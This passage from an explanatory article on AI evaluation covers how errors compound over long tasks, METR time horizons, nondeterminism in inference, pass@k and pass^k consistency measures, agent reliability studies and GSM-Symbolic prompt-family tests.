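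The same reply pointed out that the river puzzles with six or more pairs of travellers and a boat for three have no solution, so the models' zero scores on them are meaningless. This objection is also correct, but it doesn't explain the failures on smaller puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed with three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves.

Sinha and colleagues argued instead that the models had the right plan but failed to execute it. Their evidence is that the models followed the correct procedure for many moves before going wrong. The compounding formula shows how such execution errors could look like a sudden collapse. The table assumes 99.9% accuracy on every move.

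| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 11 | 2,047 | 13% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

The error rate per move stays the same, but each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so adding five disks cuts the success rate from 88% to 2%. This explanation also fits the finding that giving the model the algorithm did not help, since a model that already knows the algorithm gains little from being told it. A later system completed a Tower of Hanoi of more than a million moves without an error by splitting the work into single steps.

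Execution errors do not explain the failures on the river puzzle. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on the 31 moves of a five-disk Tower of Hanoi, so it should have managed the river puzzle's 11 moves if length were the only difficulty. Choosing the moves is harder in the river puzzle, and the Apple researchers suggested that larger versions of it are also rare in training data. Execution errors are a convincing explanation for the Tower of Hanoi failures, but the models may still be unable to plan solutions to some other puzzles.

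Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) tested 101 models on *BeyondBench*, a set of 44 algorithmic tasks that avoids the first two objections. A program generates new puzzles, confirms that each has a solution, and shrinks any puzzle whose answer would exceed 85% of the model's output limit. For models that can write 32,000 tokens, Tower of Hanoi puzzles have at most eight disks.

Accuracy still fell sharply on the harder tasks. On the ten hardest, which include the Tower of Hanoi and Sudoku, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 56%, Qwen2.5-72B 33% and Llama-3.3-70B 27%. Impossible puzzles cannot explain these failures, and lack of space for the answer probably does not either.

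These averages do not show whether the models failed at planning or at execution. The Tower of Hanoi has a long solution that follows a simple rule, while a Sudoku has a short solution that can take a lot of searching to find. Without tools, GPT-5's overall accuracy was 16.8% lower and GPT-5 nano's was 44% lower, but this comparison does not separate planning from execution either, because a program can both search for a solution and carry it out. The models tested in *BeyondBench* are also no longer current.

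### Time horizons at 50% and 80% success

Most real tasks do not divide into equal steps, so METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the main measure, the 50% time horizon, which is the length of tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a two-hour horizon often finishes two-hour tasks several times faster than a person, so the horizon does not show how long the model itself works.

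METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them. For most tasks, METR pays professionals to do them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Each model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its success rates:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

Here $t$ is the human time for the task, $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon, where the curve passes through 80%, is $h \times (1/4)^{1/\beta}$.

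A 50% success rate on two-hour tasks could mean that the model has an even chance on every such task, or that it always completes half of them and never completes the rest. GPT-5, whose 50% time horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, fell between these two cases. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

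Horizons have grown quickly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. A year later, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In METR's November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) used new, harder tasks, on which public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours, and found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with every seven months in the original study.

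The individual estimates are much less certain than the trend. METR (2026) examined its own assumptions in a technical note and found that plausible values often differed by up to a factor of two in either direction, mainly because the result depends on which tasks are in the test. Excluding the few tasks that METR has published cut Opus 4.6's estimated horizon from 12 hours to about 7.

The note also describes how a few unexpected failures on short tasks can make a model look better at long ones. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon rose from a little over one hour to more than two. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so to allow for failures on very easy tasks it has to slope gently everywhere, which overestimates success on very long tasks.

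A reanalysis by the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that doubling times changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. The horizons were less stable, because a consistent error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, and they would have to be very short. Even with no failures, it would take 299 tasks to show, with 95% confidence, that a model fails less than 1% of the time. Faulty tasks would also distort the result. If 2% of the tasks were impossible, no model could reach 99% at any length.

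### Do AI agents have a half-life?

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) suggested a way to estimate the missing figure. He applied the compounding formula to METR's data, measuring task length in minutes of human time instead of steps. In his model, an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute's worth of work, however much it has already done. Its success rate therefore falls exponentially as tasks get longer, and the 50% horizon is the half-life.

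The build-up of errors can explain why an agent with a time horizon of one day cannot simply do two days' work. If it has a 50% chance of completing each day's work, it has only a 25% chance of completing both. In general, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate.

Ord found that this simple curve fitted the data about as well as METR's, although it has one adjustable number instead of two. It predicts that the 80% horizon is 32% of the 50% horizon. The measured figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 25%, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. The fit was worse across METR's models as a whole, where the figure was roughly 20%.

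People's success rates clearly did not follow the curve for a constant failure rate. They succeeded on about 50% of tasks of an hour and a half and on more than 20% of 12-hour tasks. A constant failure rate would have left them with 0.4% on the 12-hour tasks. (Ord's paper gives 6.25%, which is an arithmetic slip.)

Ord withdrew the hypothesis in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted another researcher's finding that a Weibull curve describes the data better. If $T$ is the 50% horizon, this curve is

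$$P(\text{success}) = 0.5^{(t/T)^k}.$$

With $k = 1$, this model is the same as Ord's original. With $k$ below 1, the hazard rate (the chance of failing in the next minute) falls as the task goes on. The estimated $k$ was below 1 for every AI model, usually about 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. The table shows what these values imply.

| Task length compared with the 50% horizon | Constant hazard ($k=1$) | AI agents ($k=0.6$) | People ($k=0.37$) |
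|---|---|---|---|
| One hundredth | 99.3% | 95.7% | 88.1% |
| One tenth | 93.3% | 84.0% | 74.4% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Ten times | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

Agents do better than the constant-hazard model predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon and worse on shorter ones. The weaker results on shorter tasks make the outlook for dependable use worse, because an agent with $k = 0.6$ still fails more than 4% of the time on tasks a hundredth as long as its 50% horizon.

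A falling hazard rate can coexist with self-conditioning, which makes later errors more likely, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can make the overall rate fall even if the rate is constant within each task. Agents fail most of the hard tasks early, so the long tasks they complete are mostly the easier ones. GPT-5 always solved a third of METR's tasks and never solved another third, which suggests that the tasks are such a mixture.

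The time a task takes humans is also an imperfect measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty barely increases between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, whereas a constant hazard rate per minute would make the 30-minute tasks much harder. This small increase also means that progress from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

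### Longer tasks and dependable ones

Sinha and colleagues are optimistic about compounding because small gains in step accuracy can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can complete. Raising step accuracy from 99% to 99.5% adds only half a percentage point to the score on a single-step test, but it doubles the 50% horizon, the number of steps a model has an even chance of completing without error, from 69 to 138. The next doubling needs a gain of only a quarter of a percentage point. Scores on short tasks can therefore level off while the length of tasks a model can complete keeps growing exponentially. METR has measured exponential growth in task length, but its measurements do not show that better step accuracy caused it.

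A long 50% horizon is most useful when the results are easy to check. A programmer with good automated tests can let an agent attempt a 12-hour task, keep the result if it passes and discard it otherwise. Without such tests, the programmer may need hours to find out which half of the results are wrong.

For work that needs 99% reliability, the 50% horizon gives very little guidance. A model with a 12-hour 50% horizon would have a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes under a constant hazard rate, but only 37 seconds with $k = 0.6$. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times higher. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

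Ordinary work is also less tidy than METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and automatic scoring. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam (2026) compared estimates based on METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam extrapolated the estimates from the models' scores on other benchmarks, so part of the gap may come from that extrapolation.

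Horizons at high success rates should still grow if the trend continues, because METR's original study found almost the same doubling time at 80% success as at 50%. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about 22 months after the 50% horizon if the hazard rate is constant, and about three years after it if $k$ is 0.6.

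## Different results when the same question is asked again

METR ran each task several times, which let METR separate the tasks that GPT-5 always solved from those it solved only sometimes. A single run cannot show how often the result changes when the question stays the same.

### Why runs differ

The obvious source of variation is random decoding. A model gives each possible next token a score $z_i$, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

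$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

$T$ is the temperature. With only two candidates, scored 2 and 1, the higher-scoring one has a 73% chance of being chosen at temperature 1 and an 88% chance at 0.5. The higher-scoring candidate's chance approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero, so temperature zero means greedy decoding. At higher temperatures, one unlikely token can change the rest of an answer, because every later token depends on the text so far.

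Some variation remains at temperature zero because computers round numbers, so the result of a long addition can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result back to 100, and the same happens when it adds another 0.4. If it adds the two 0.4s first to get 0.8, and then adds 100, it rounds the result to 101.

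Adding the same numbers in the same order always gives the same result, even with rounding. But servers process many users' requests together in a batch, and the software can add the numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. Horace He described this problem in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post on *Connectionism*, the research blog of the AI company Thinking Machines. The post gives varying server load, and therefore varying batch size, as the main reason nearly all providers' models are nondeterministic (quoted in Willison, 2025).

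The rounding differences are tiny, so they matter only when the top two tokens have almost the same score. Those tokens can then swap places, and the answers diverge from that point. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) reports that 1,000 identical runs in the experiment produced 80 different outputs. With software that keeps the order of additions the same for every batch size, all the outputs matched. Morph, which sells a code-editing model, puts the overhead of full determinism at about 34%.

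Eighty outputs could all be worded differently while many of them give the same answer. When Faghih and colleagues repeated greedy runs, correctness changed in less than 5% of cases. Agents' results can also vary because the websites, tools and people they deal with can respond differently each time.

### At least one success, or all of them

Evaluators summarise repeated runs with two measures. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at the same task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all $k$ succeed. If a model has a chance $p$ of succeeding at a task, and attempts are independent, then averaging over tasks gives

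$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}\big[1-(1-p)^k\big], \qquad \text{pass\^{}}k = \mathbb{E}\big[p^k\big].$$

Pass@k suits work that is easy to check, such as a program that comes with tests, while pass^k is better for work in which every attempt counts, such as handling the same refund request from eight customers.

Nobody knows $p$ exactly, so evaluators estimate both measures from $n$ runs of each task, of which $c$ succeed:

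$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right], \qquad \text{pass\^{}}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right].$$

The denominator of each fraction is the number of ways to choose $k$ of the $n$ runs. Suppose a model succeeds on six of eight runs and $k$ is 2. Both runs succeed in 15 of the 28 possible pairs and both fail in one, so the estimate of pass^2 is 15/28, or 54%, and the estimate of pass@2 is 27/28, or 96%.

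Squaring the observed success rate of 75% gives an estimate of 56% for pass^k. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) explain in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that such estimates are too high on average, because they in effect let the same run count more than once.

Estimates for single tasks are unreliable when there are few runs. A task with a 90% success rate has a 59% chance of succeeding on all five runs, and its pass^5 is then estimated at 100%. More runs make these estimates more reliable, but they do not remove the need for more tasks. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 runs on each of 20 tasks. When they treated the 400 results as independent, the standard error of the mean was 2.5 percentage points. The correct figure was 7.3, because the results came from only 20 tasks.

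### Two models that score 90%

Two hypothetical models each have 90% accuracy. The erratic model has a 90% chance of success on every task, while the fixed model always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails the rest.

| Measure | Erratic model | Fixed model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on one run | 90% | 90% |
| pass^2 | 81% | 90% |
| pass^8 | 43% | 90% |
| pass@8 | over 99.9% | 90% |

The erratic model's pass^8 is $0.9^8$, the lowest value possible for a model with 90% accuracy. To see why, let $a$ be the average of $p$ over tasks. For $k$ of 2 or more, the curve $p^k$ bends upwards, so it never falls below the straight line that touches it at $a$:

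$$p^k \ge a^k + k\,a^{k-1}(p-a).$$

Averaging both sides over tasks removes the last term, because the average of $p-a$ is zero. This leaves

$$\mathbb{E}[p^k] \ge a^k,$$

and the two sides are equal only if every task has the same chance of success. When $k$ is 2, the difference between them is exactly the variance of $p$ between tasks. Pass^k cannot exceed $a$ either, because $p^k$ is never larger than $p$.

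Pass^k therefore lies between $a^k$ and $a$. A value near $a^k$ means that the model can fail almost any task on any run, while a value near $a$ means that it fails the same tasks every time, so retrying them is of little use.

The gap between pass@k and pass^k is the chance that $k$ runs of a task include both a success and a failure. This gap is zero for the fixed model and, at $k=8$, 57 percentage points for the erratic model. A large gap means that the model can solve many tasks that it does not solve reliably.

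Training can reduce the variation between attempts. Milletarì and Kundu compared an open model, Qwen-3.8-27b, with a version given further reinforcement learning, on about 500 business tasks. The training raised average success in all five business areas, by 4 to 15 points. But the difference in pass@5, the chance of solving a task at least once in five attempts, was not statistically significant, and pass@20 was almost the same for both versions. This suggests the training mainly made the model more dependable on tasks it could already solve some of the time.

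### A threshold between one and all

Pass@k accepts a single success in $k$ attempts, while pass^k rejects a single failure. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?*, proposed G-Pass@k, which allows anything in between. The evaluator chooses a threshold $\tau$ between 0 and 1, and the model has to succeed on at least that share of the $k$ attempts. The estimate is

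$$\text{G-Pass@}k_\tau = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\sum_{j=\lceil \tau k\rceil}^{c} \frac{\binom{c}{j}\binom{n-c}{k-j}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right],$$

where $\lceil \tau k\rceil$ is $\tau k$ rounded up to a whole number. With $\tau = 1$ this is pass^k, and as $\tau$ approaches zero it becomes pass@k. A summary version, mG-Pass@k, averages the results over the thresholds above one half. For 16 attempts, that means the average over requirements of 9, 10 and so on up to 16 successes.

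LiveMathBench is a set of competition and exam problems, and the researchers ran each question 48 times. The table shows some results for models from 2024 and early 2025.

| Model | Greedy accuracy | At least 8 of 16 right | At least 12 of 16 right | All 16 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81.1% | 83.6% | 79.1% | 69.5% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 72.7% | 74.9% | 65.8% | 40.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 59.1% | 55.9% | 47.3% | 31.0% |
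| Mistral Large | 41.6% | 39.4% | 37.1% | 32.9% |

Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 17.5 points higher than Mistral Large on greedy accuracy, but slightly lower when a problem counted as solved only if all 16 answers were correct. Mistral Large solved nearly the same problems each time.

### τ-bench and the first pass^k scores

Pass^k comes from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer-service agents with 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. The agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up and changes records in a database, and has to follow a written policy. One customer, for example, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The agent succeeds if the database ends up in the one correct state and the agent's messages contain the information the customer needs.

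The best agent at the time, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o, completed 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was below 25%. If every task had been equally likely to fail, its pass^8 would have been only 2%. Its failures were therefore partly erratic and partly tied to particular tasks.

In τ-bench, the agent ran at temperature 0, while another language model played the customer at temperature 1. The customer's instructions stayed the same, but its messages varied in wording between conversations. The score therefore reflects this variation as well as the agent's own randomness. That is reasonable for customer service, because real customers also word the same request differently.

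### Thirty runs of the same test

Variation between runs can also change which system appears better. *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) ran each system 30 times on six sets of tasks, from arithmetic puzzles to sonnet writing. It compared 12 models and, separately, used a single small model to compare 10 reasoning strategies, such as chain of thought and searches over many partial solutions.

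On questions that require facts from several articles, the best strategy beat its closest competitor in only 77% of paired runs, so an evaluator who ran each strategy once would have had about a one in four chance of not seeing the better one win. The best model beat its closest competitor in 88% of paired runs.

In the combinations of strategy and task that the researchers checked, scores varied about as much between runs at temperature zero as between runs at temperature 0.7, and sometimes more. Many of these strategies call the model repeatedly and build on its earlier outputs, so a small early difference has more chances to grow.

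Potatmitis and colleagues also analysed why individual results varied. About three-quarters of the variation was due mainly to differences between tasks, questions and systems. Shifts that affected a whole run accounted for only about 1%. They could not tie the remaining quarter to any factor they had recorded. But their analysis already allowed for how well each system did on each question, so much of this remainder probably comes from the same system doing well on a question in one run and badly in another. These changes largely cancel out over a long test, so the total score can look stable even when individual answers vary between runs.

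### Computer use with the randomness removed

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, looked for the causes of such changes in agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. The tasks came from OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday desktop work. An agent based on GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts but only about 36% all ten times, so it succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for about 42% of the tasks.

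The table compares measured pass^k scores from this study and from τ-bench with the scores that the same accuracy would give if all tasks were equally hard.

| Agent | Attempts that must all succeed | Accuracy on one attempt | Expected if all tasks were equally hard | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, τ-bench shop tasks | 8 | 61.2% | 2.0% | under 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, OSWorld | 3 | 70.2% | 34.6% | 61.2% |
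| GPT-5, OSWorld | 3 | 57.6% | 19.1% | 45.4% |
| Kimi 2.5, OSWorld | 3 | 50.8% | 13.1% | 35.7% |

To test how much the model's randomness matters, the researchers ran three smaller open models at temperature zero, with software that removed the batch effects. The share of tasks solved on all three attempts rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a Qwen model.

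Even then, the agents' results varied. The Qwen model succeeded on 29.3% of single attempts, but its rate for three successes in a row was 16.6%. A deterministic model does the same thing whenever it sees the same screens, so the remaining differences probably came from the computer, where a window can take longer to load on one run than on another. In a separate test, cosmetic changes to the screen reduced Claude Sonnet 4.6's score for three successes from 61.2% to 55.7%. GPT-5's score also fell, though not by a statistically significant amount, and Kimi's barely changed.

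Unclear instructions were another cause. When the researchers rewrote the tasks to spell out what counted as success, GPT-5's score for succeeding three times on the same task rose from 45.4% to 57.6%. They took the missing details from the scoring programs, which real users don't have. Still, the result shows that some apparent unreliability comes from an agent choosing between reasonable readings of a vague request.

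Removing randomness does not by itself make a model more accurate. If a developer made the invented erratic model deterministic, it would fail on the same tenth of tasks every time, with no pattern to which tasks those were. Its pass^8 would rise from 43% to 90% and its pass@8 would fall to 90%, but its accuracy would stay the same. A user who got a wrong answer could no longer get a right one by asking the same question again, although a slightly different question might still produce one.

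### Twelve measures of reliability

In the broadest study of agents' consistency so far, Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and May 2026. They borrowed four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and defined twelve measures for them.

| Dimension | What the measures cover |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same types of action, take actions in the same order, and use similar amounts of time and money |
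| Robustness | How much accuracy survives tool failures, changes in data formats and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate (calibration), whether it is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails (discrimination), and a score that combines the two |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

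They used two benchmarks. One was GAIA, which has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. The other was the airline part of τ-bench, cut from 50 tasks to 26 because an earlier audit had found errors in the rest. Each agent attempted each task five times. The temperature was zero, except for reasoning models, which do not let users set it.

The measure of outcome consistency starts from a task's success rate $p$. The variance of a right-or-wrong result is $p(1-p)$, which is largest, at 0.25, when $p$ is one half. Dividing by this maximum and subtracting from 1 gives

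$$C_{\text{out}} = 1 - \frac{p(1-p)}{0.25} = (2p-1)^2,$$

which the researchers average over tasks. The published version of the paper corrects a mistake in how an earlier preprint calculated this measure. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all the runs have the same result, 0.36 if one differs and 0.04 if two differ. A task that succeeds half the time at random should score 0, but with only five runs it scores 0.2 on average, because some of the runs agree by luck.

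Accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of model releases, but overall reliability, an average of consistency, robustness and predictability, improved only a little. It improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where agents work on the open web and can fail in many more ways. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average could hide rare but severe harm.

The dimensions also improved unevenly. Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Agents tended to choose similar types of action on each run but take them in a different order. Most agents handled tool failures well. Newer models estimated their overall success rate more accurately and broke fewer rules. On GAIA, however, they did not get better at telling which of their answers were wrong, which is the ability that matters most to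 a user deciding which results to check.

$C_{\text{out}}$ gives a model the same score on a task it always fails as on one it always completes, so the consistency results need careful interpretation. If a new model succeeds half the time on a task that the old one always failed, accuracy goes up and consistency goes down, even though the new model is better. Rabanser and colleagues observed that some models were more consistent on harder tasks, probably because they nearly always failed them. Slow progress on this measure is therefore weaker evidence of a problem than slow progress on pass^k would be. The τ-bench results also come from only 26 tasks.

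### Does enough capability bring reliability?

One objection to measuring reliability separately is that sufficiently capable models will also be reliable. A model with 100% accuracy gets every run right, so it is perfectly consistent. If so, developers could work on accuracy and let consistency follow.

Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfect models but think it has little practical use. Current models are far from perfect on realistic agent tasks, and the group expects this to last because researchers keep writing harder benchmarks. It argues that, until models are perfect, developers cannot tell from accuracy alone whether a model fails on an identifiable group of tasks or on different tasks from run to run.

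The table gives the lowest and highest possible values of pass^k at each level of accuracy. These limits help show where each side is right.

| Accuracy | pass^8 | pass^1000 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 43% to 90% | almost 0% to 90% |
| 99% | 92.3% to 99% | 0.004% to 99% |
| 99.9% | 99.2% to 99.9% | 36.8% to 99.9% |

A model with 99.9% average accuracy will nearly always succeed on all eight runs of a task, whether its errors occur at random or always on the same tasks. Over a thousand runs of one task, the chance of a perfect record is about 37% if errors occur independently on each run, and 99.9% if the model always fails on 0.1% of tasks and never on the rest. A company that runs a task that often can't tell from accuracy alone which to expect. Higher accuracy does make results more consistent, but the accuracy needed depends on the number of repetitions.

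Current models do well enough on elementary tasks that the objection has some merit, though the top models in *Humanity's First Exam* still scored about ten points lower when they had to be right on all 16 tries. The reply is more convincing for long agent tasks, if someone can identify the tasks that always fail.

Consistency is not always desirable, either. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a brainstorming tool, which would not be very useful if it produced the same ideas every time.

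### Consistent and wrong

A model that gives the same wrong answer on every run gets a perfect score for outcome consistency. Suppose someone needs a boat repaired at a dock 100 metres along the shore and asks whether to walk or sail there. The answer is to sail, because the boat has to be at the dock. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) put 100 questions with similar traps to eight models, several times each. GPT-4o, an older model, got all five questions of the boat type wrong on every run. On three of the 100 questions, all eight models were wrong on every run.

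Coding agents make similar errors in real work. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) gave four models five attempts at each of 50 bugs from well-known Python projects. The agent could submit a patch (a change to the code), and the project's own tests determined whether it worked.

| Model | Attempts that submitted a patch | Attempts that fixed the bug | Bugs with five submitted patches, all wrong |
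|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97% | 65% | 7 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 of 50 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 of 50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 of 50 |

An operator who tracked only whether the agents finished their work would have rated GPT-5 best and Gemini worst, although Gemini fixed more bugs. When Gemini failed, it more often submitted nothing, so the user at least knows the bug is still there.

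GPT-5's failures were far too concentrated on particular bugs to be due to chance. If each attempt had had a 44% chance of success, GPT-5 would have failed all five attempts on about three of the 50 bugs, but it did so on 19. For all four models, most bugs had either five successes or none.

Mehta argues that an agent misreads the problem in the same way each time and so writes the same wrong fix. The five wrong patches for a bug were much more alike than patches for different bugs, but this is weak evidence because any two patches for the same bug are likely to change the same part of the code. The failures that the models shared are better evidence. For seven bugs, at least three of the four models wrote five wrong patches each, which suggests that the bug reports themselves point towards the wrong fix. Some of those bugs could also have faulty tests, which would reject a correct patch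 every time.

Asking GPT-5 to take more care made little difference. It fixed 44.4% of the bugs with no extra instruction, 46.0% when it first had to state its understanding of the problem, and 44.0% when it first had to write a test that reproduced the bug. Majority voting over several runs cannot correct such errors either, because the wrong answer is the most common one.

Variation between runs can be harmless, since two different patches can both correctly fix the same bug. Claude 4.5 Sonnet fixed the most bugs, even though its patches for the same bug varied more from run to run than any other model's.

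## Different results on equivalent versions of a question

A model can answer a question correctly on every run and still fail when the names or numbers in it change. Repeating the question cannot reveal this, so researchers also test prompt families, sets of prompts that pose the same kind of problem with different surface details.

### From a template to a family

Researchers usually build a family of equivalent questions by turning one question into a template. In one school mathematics problem, Sophie has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings for her nephew. She buys a tube of bouncy balls, which brings the total to 62 toys. The number of balls in the tube is therefore 62 − (31 + 8 + 9) = 14. The template replaces "Sophie", "nephew" and the numbers with variables, and requires the four kinds of toy to add up to the total. A program can then fill in new values and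 calculate the answer. Other variants change the order of the sentences or the background story.

Suppose a model has these success rates on four variants of a question:

| Variant | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Original | 100% |
| New names | 100% |
| New numbers | 90% |
| Sentences in a different order | 60% |

Its average accuracy on the family is 87.5%. Its worst-variant accuracy is the lowest of the four rates, 60%. Its all-variants accuracy is the chance of getting all four right with one try at each, which is $1 \times 1 \times 0.9 \times 0.6$, or 54%. For $m$ variants with success rates $s_1, \dots, s_m$, the three measures are

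$$\text{average} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_j s_j, \qquad \text{worst-variant} = \min_j s_j, \qquad \text{all-variants} = \prod_j s_j,$$

and an evaluator averages each of them over all the families in the test. All-variants accuracy is never higher than worst-variant accuracy, and the two are equal for a deterministic model, because each of its success rates is either 0 or 1.

If each variant is run only once, a difference between two variants may be due to chance. Dalal, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging LLM Inconsistency to Boost Pass@k Performance*, tested for this on one programming task. They had each model rewrite the task in 30 ways, with new wording and a new background story, and then attempt each version 50 times. Success rates differed between versions by much more than chance would explain for both o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

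In another experiment, the average success rate over 25 versions of a task was 60%, and a one-sentence hint raised it to 68%. The success rate was still higher on some versions without the hint than on others with it. These experiments covered very few tasks, and the researchers picked tasks that the models sometimes failed, so the results do not show how common the effect is.

### GSM-Symbolic

The best-known template test, *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2025), first appeared in 2024. It took 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, and generated 50 variants of each, making 50 test sets, each with one variant of every question. It tested 25 models with greedy decoding.

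Accuracy usually fell on the variants, and changing the numbers lowered it more than changing the names. Gemma2-9b-it, a small model from Google, scored 87.0% on the original questions, 88.6% with new names, 83.1% with new numbers and 79.1% with both. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o barely changed, from 95.0% to 94.9%.

Two further changes had larger effects. One made the problems longer, for example by adding another price band and a discount to a question about the cost of a phone call. With two extra clauses, Gemma2-9b-it's accuracy fell to 41.8% and GPT-4o's to 88.0%. The longer problems are harder, though, so they are not equivalent to the originals.

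The other change added a clause that should not affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and 88 on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. On questions like this, accuracy fell by between 17.5 points (o1-preview) and 65.7 points (Phi-3-mini). Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that language models imitate solution steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically.

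### The statistical objections

Gemma2-9b's best and worst scores on the 50 test sets were more than 12 points apart. Mirzadeh and colleagues found this notable because the reasoning steps were the same in every set. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, an ICLR blog post, objected that chance alone would produce this much variation. If Gemma2-9b-it had the same chance of success on every question, its score on 100 questions would have a standard deviation of 4.1 points. The measured standard deviation was 3.0.

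The objection is correct, but the variation is still evidence of inconsistency. A model that solved either all or none of the variants of each question would get the same score on every set. If $p_t$ is the success rate on template $t$, the variance of the score is the average of $p_t(1-p_t)$ divided by 100. Gemma2-9b-it's standard deviation of 3.0 points therefore means that $p_t(1-p_t)$ averages 0.09. Its chance of solving two random variants of the same question is the average of $p_t^2$, which is $0.791 - 0.09$, or about 70%, compared with 79% for a single variant.

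Another objection was that the variants were harder. In the template for Sophie's toys, the total ranges from 100 to 500, so it cannot produce the original question, where the total is 62. ICLR Blogposts estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would do all the arithmetic in this template correctly 82.1% of the time, compared with 86.6% if the numbers were closer to the originals. That 4.5-point difference is close to the model's overall drop of 5.9 points, although one template may not represent the other 99.

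*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) confirmed that the variants contain larger numbers overall. It also repeated the test on 20 of the open models, using a statistical method that allows some templates to be harder than others. Accuracy changed significantly for only eight models, and for four of those the change was no longer significant after adjusting for the larger numbers.

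The other 12 models may also be worse at the variants than at the originals, because a test with only 100 original questions could easily miss a drop of a few points. Długosz and colleagues also argue that arithmetic mistakes should not count as failures of reasoning. That distinction matters for a theory of how models work, but either kind of mistake can leave someone with the wrong total.

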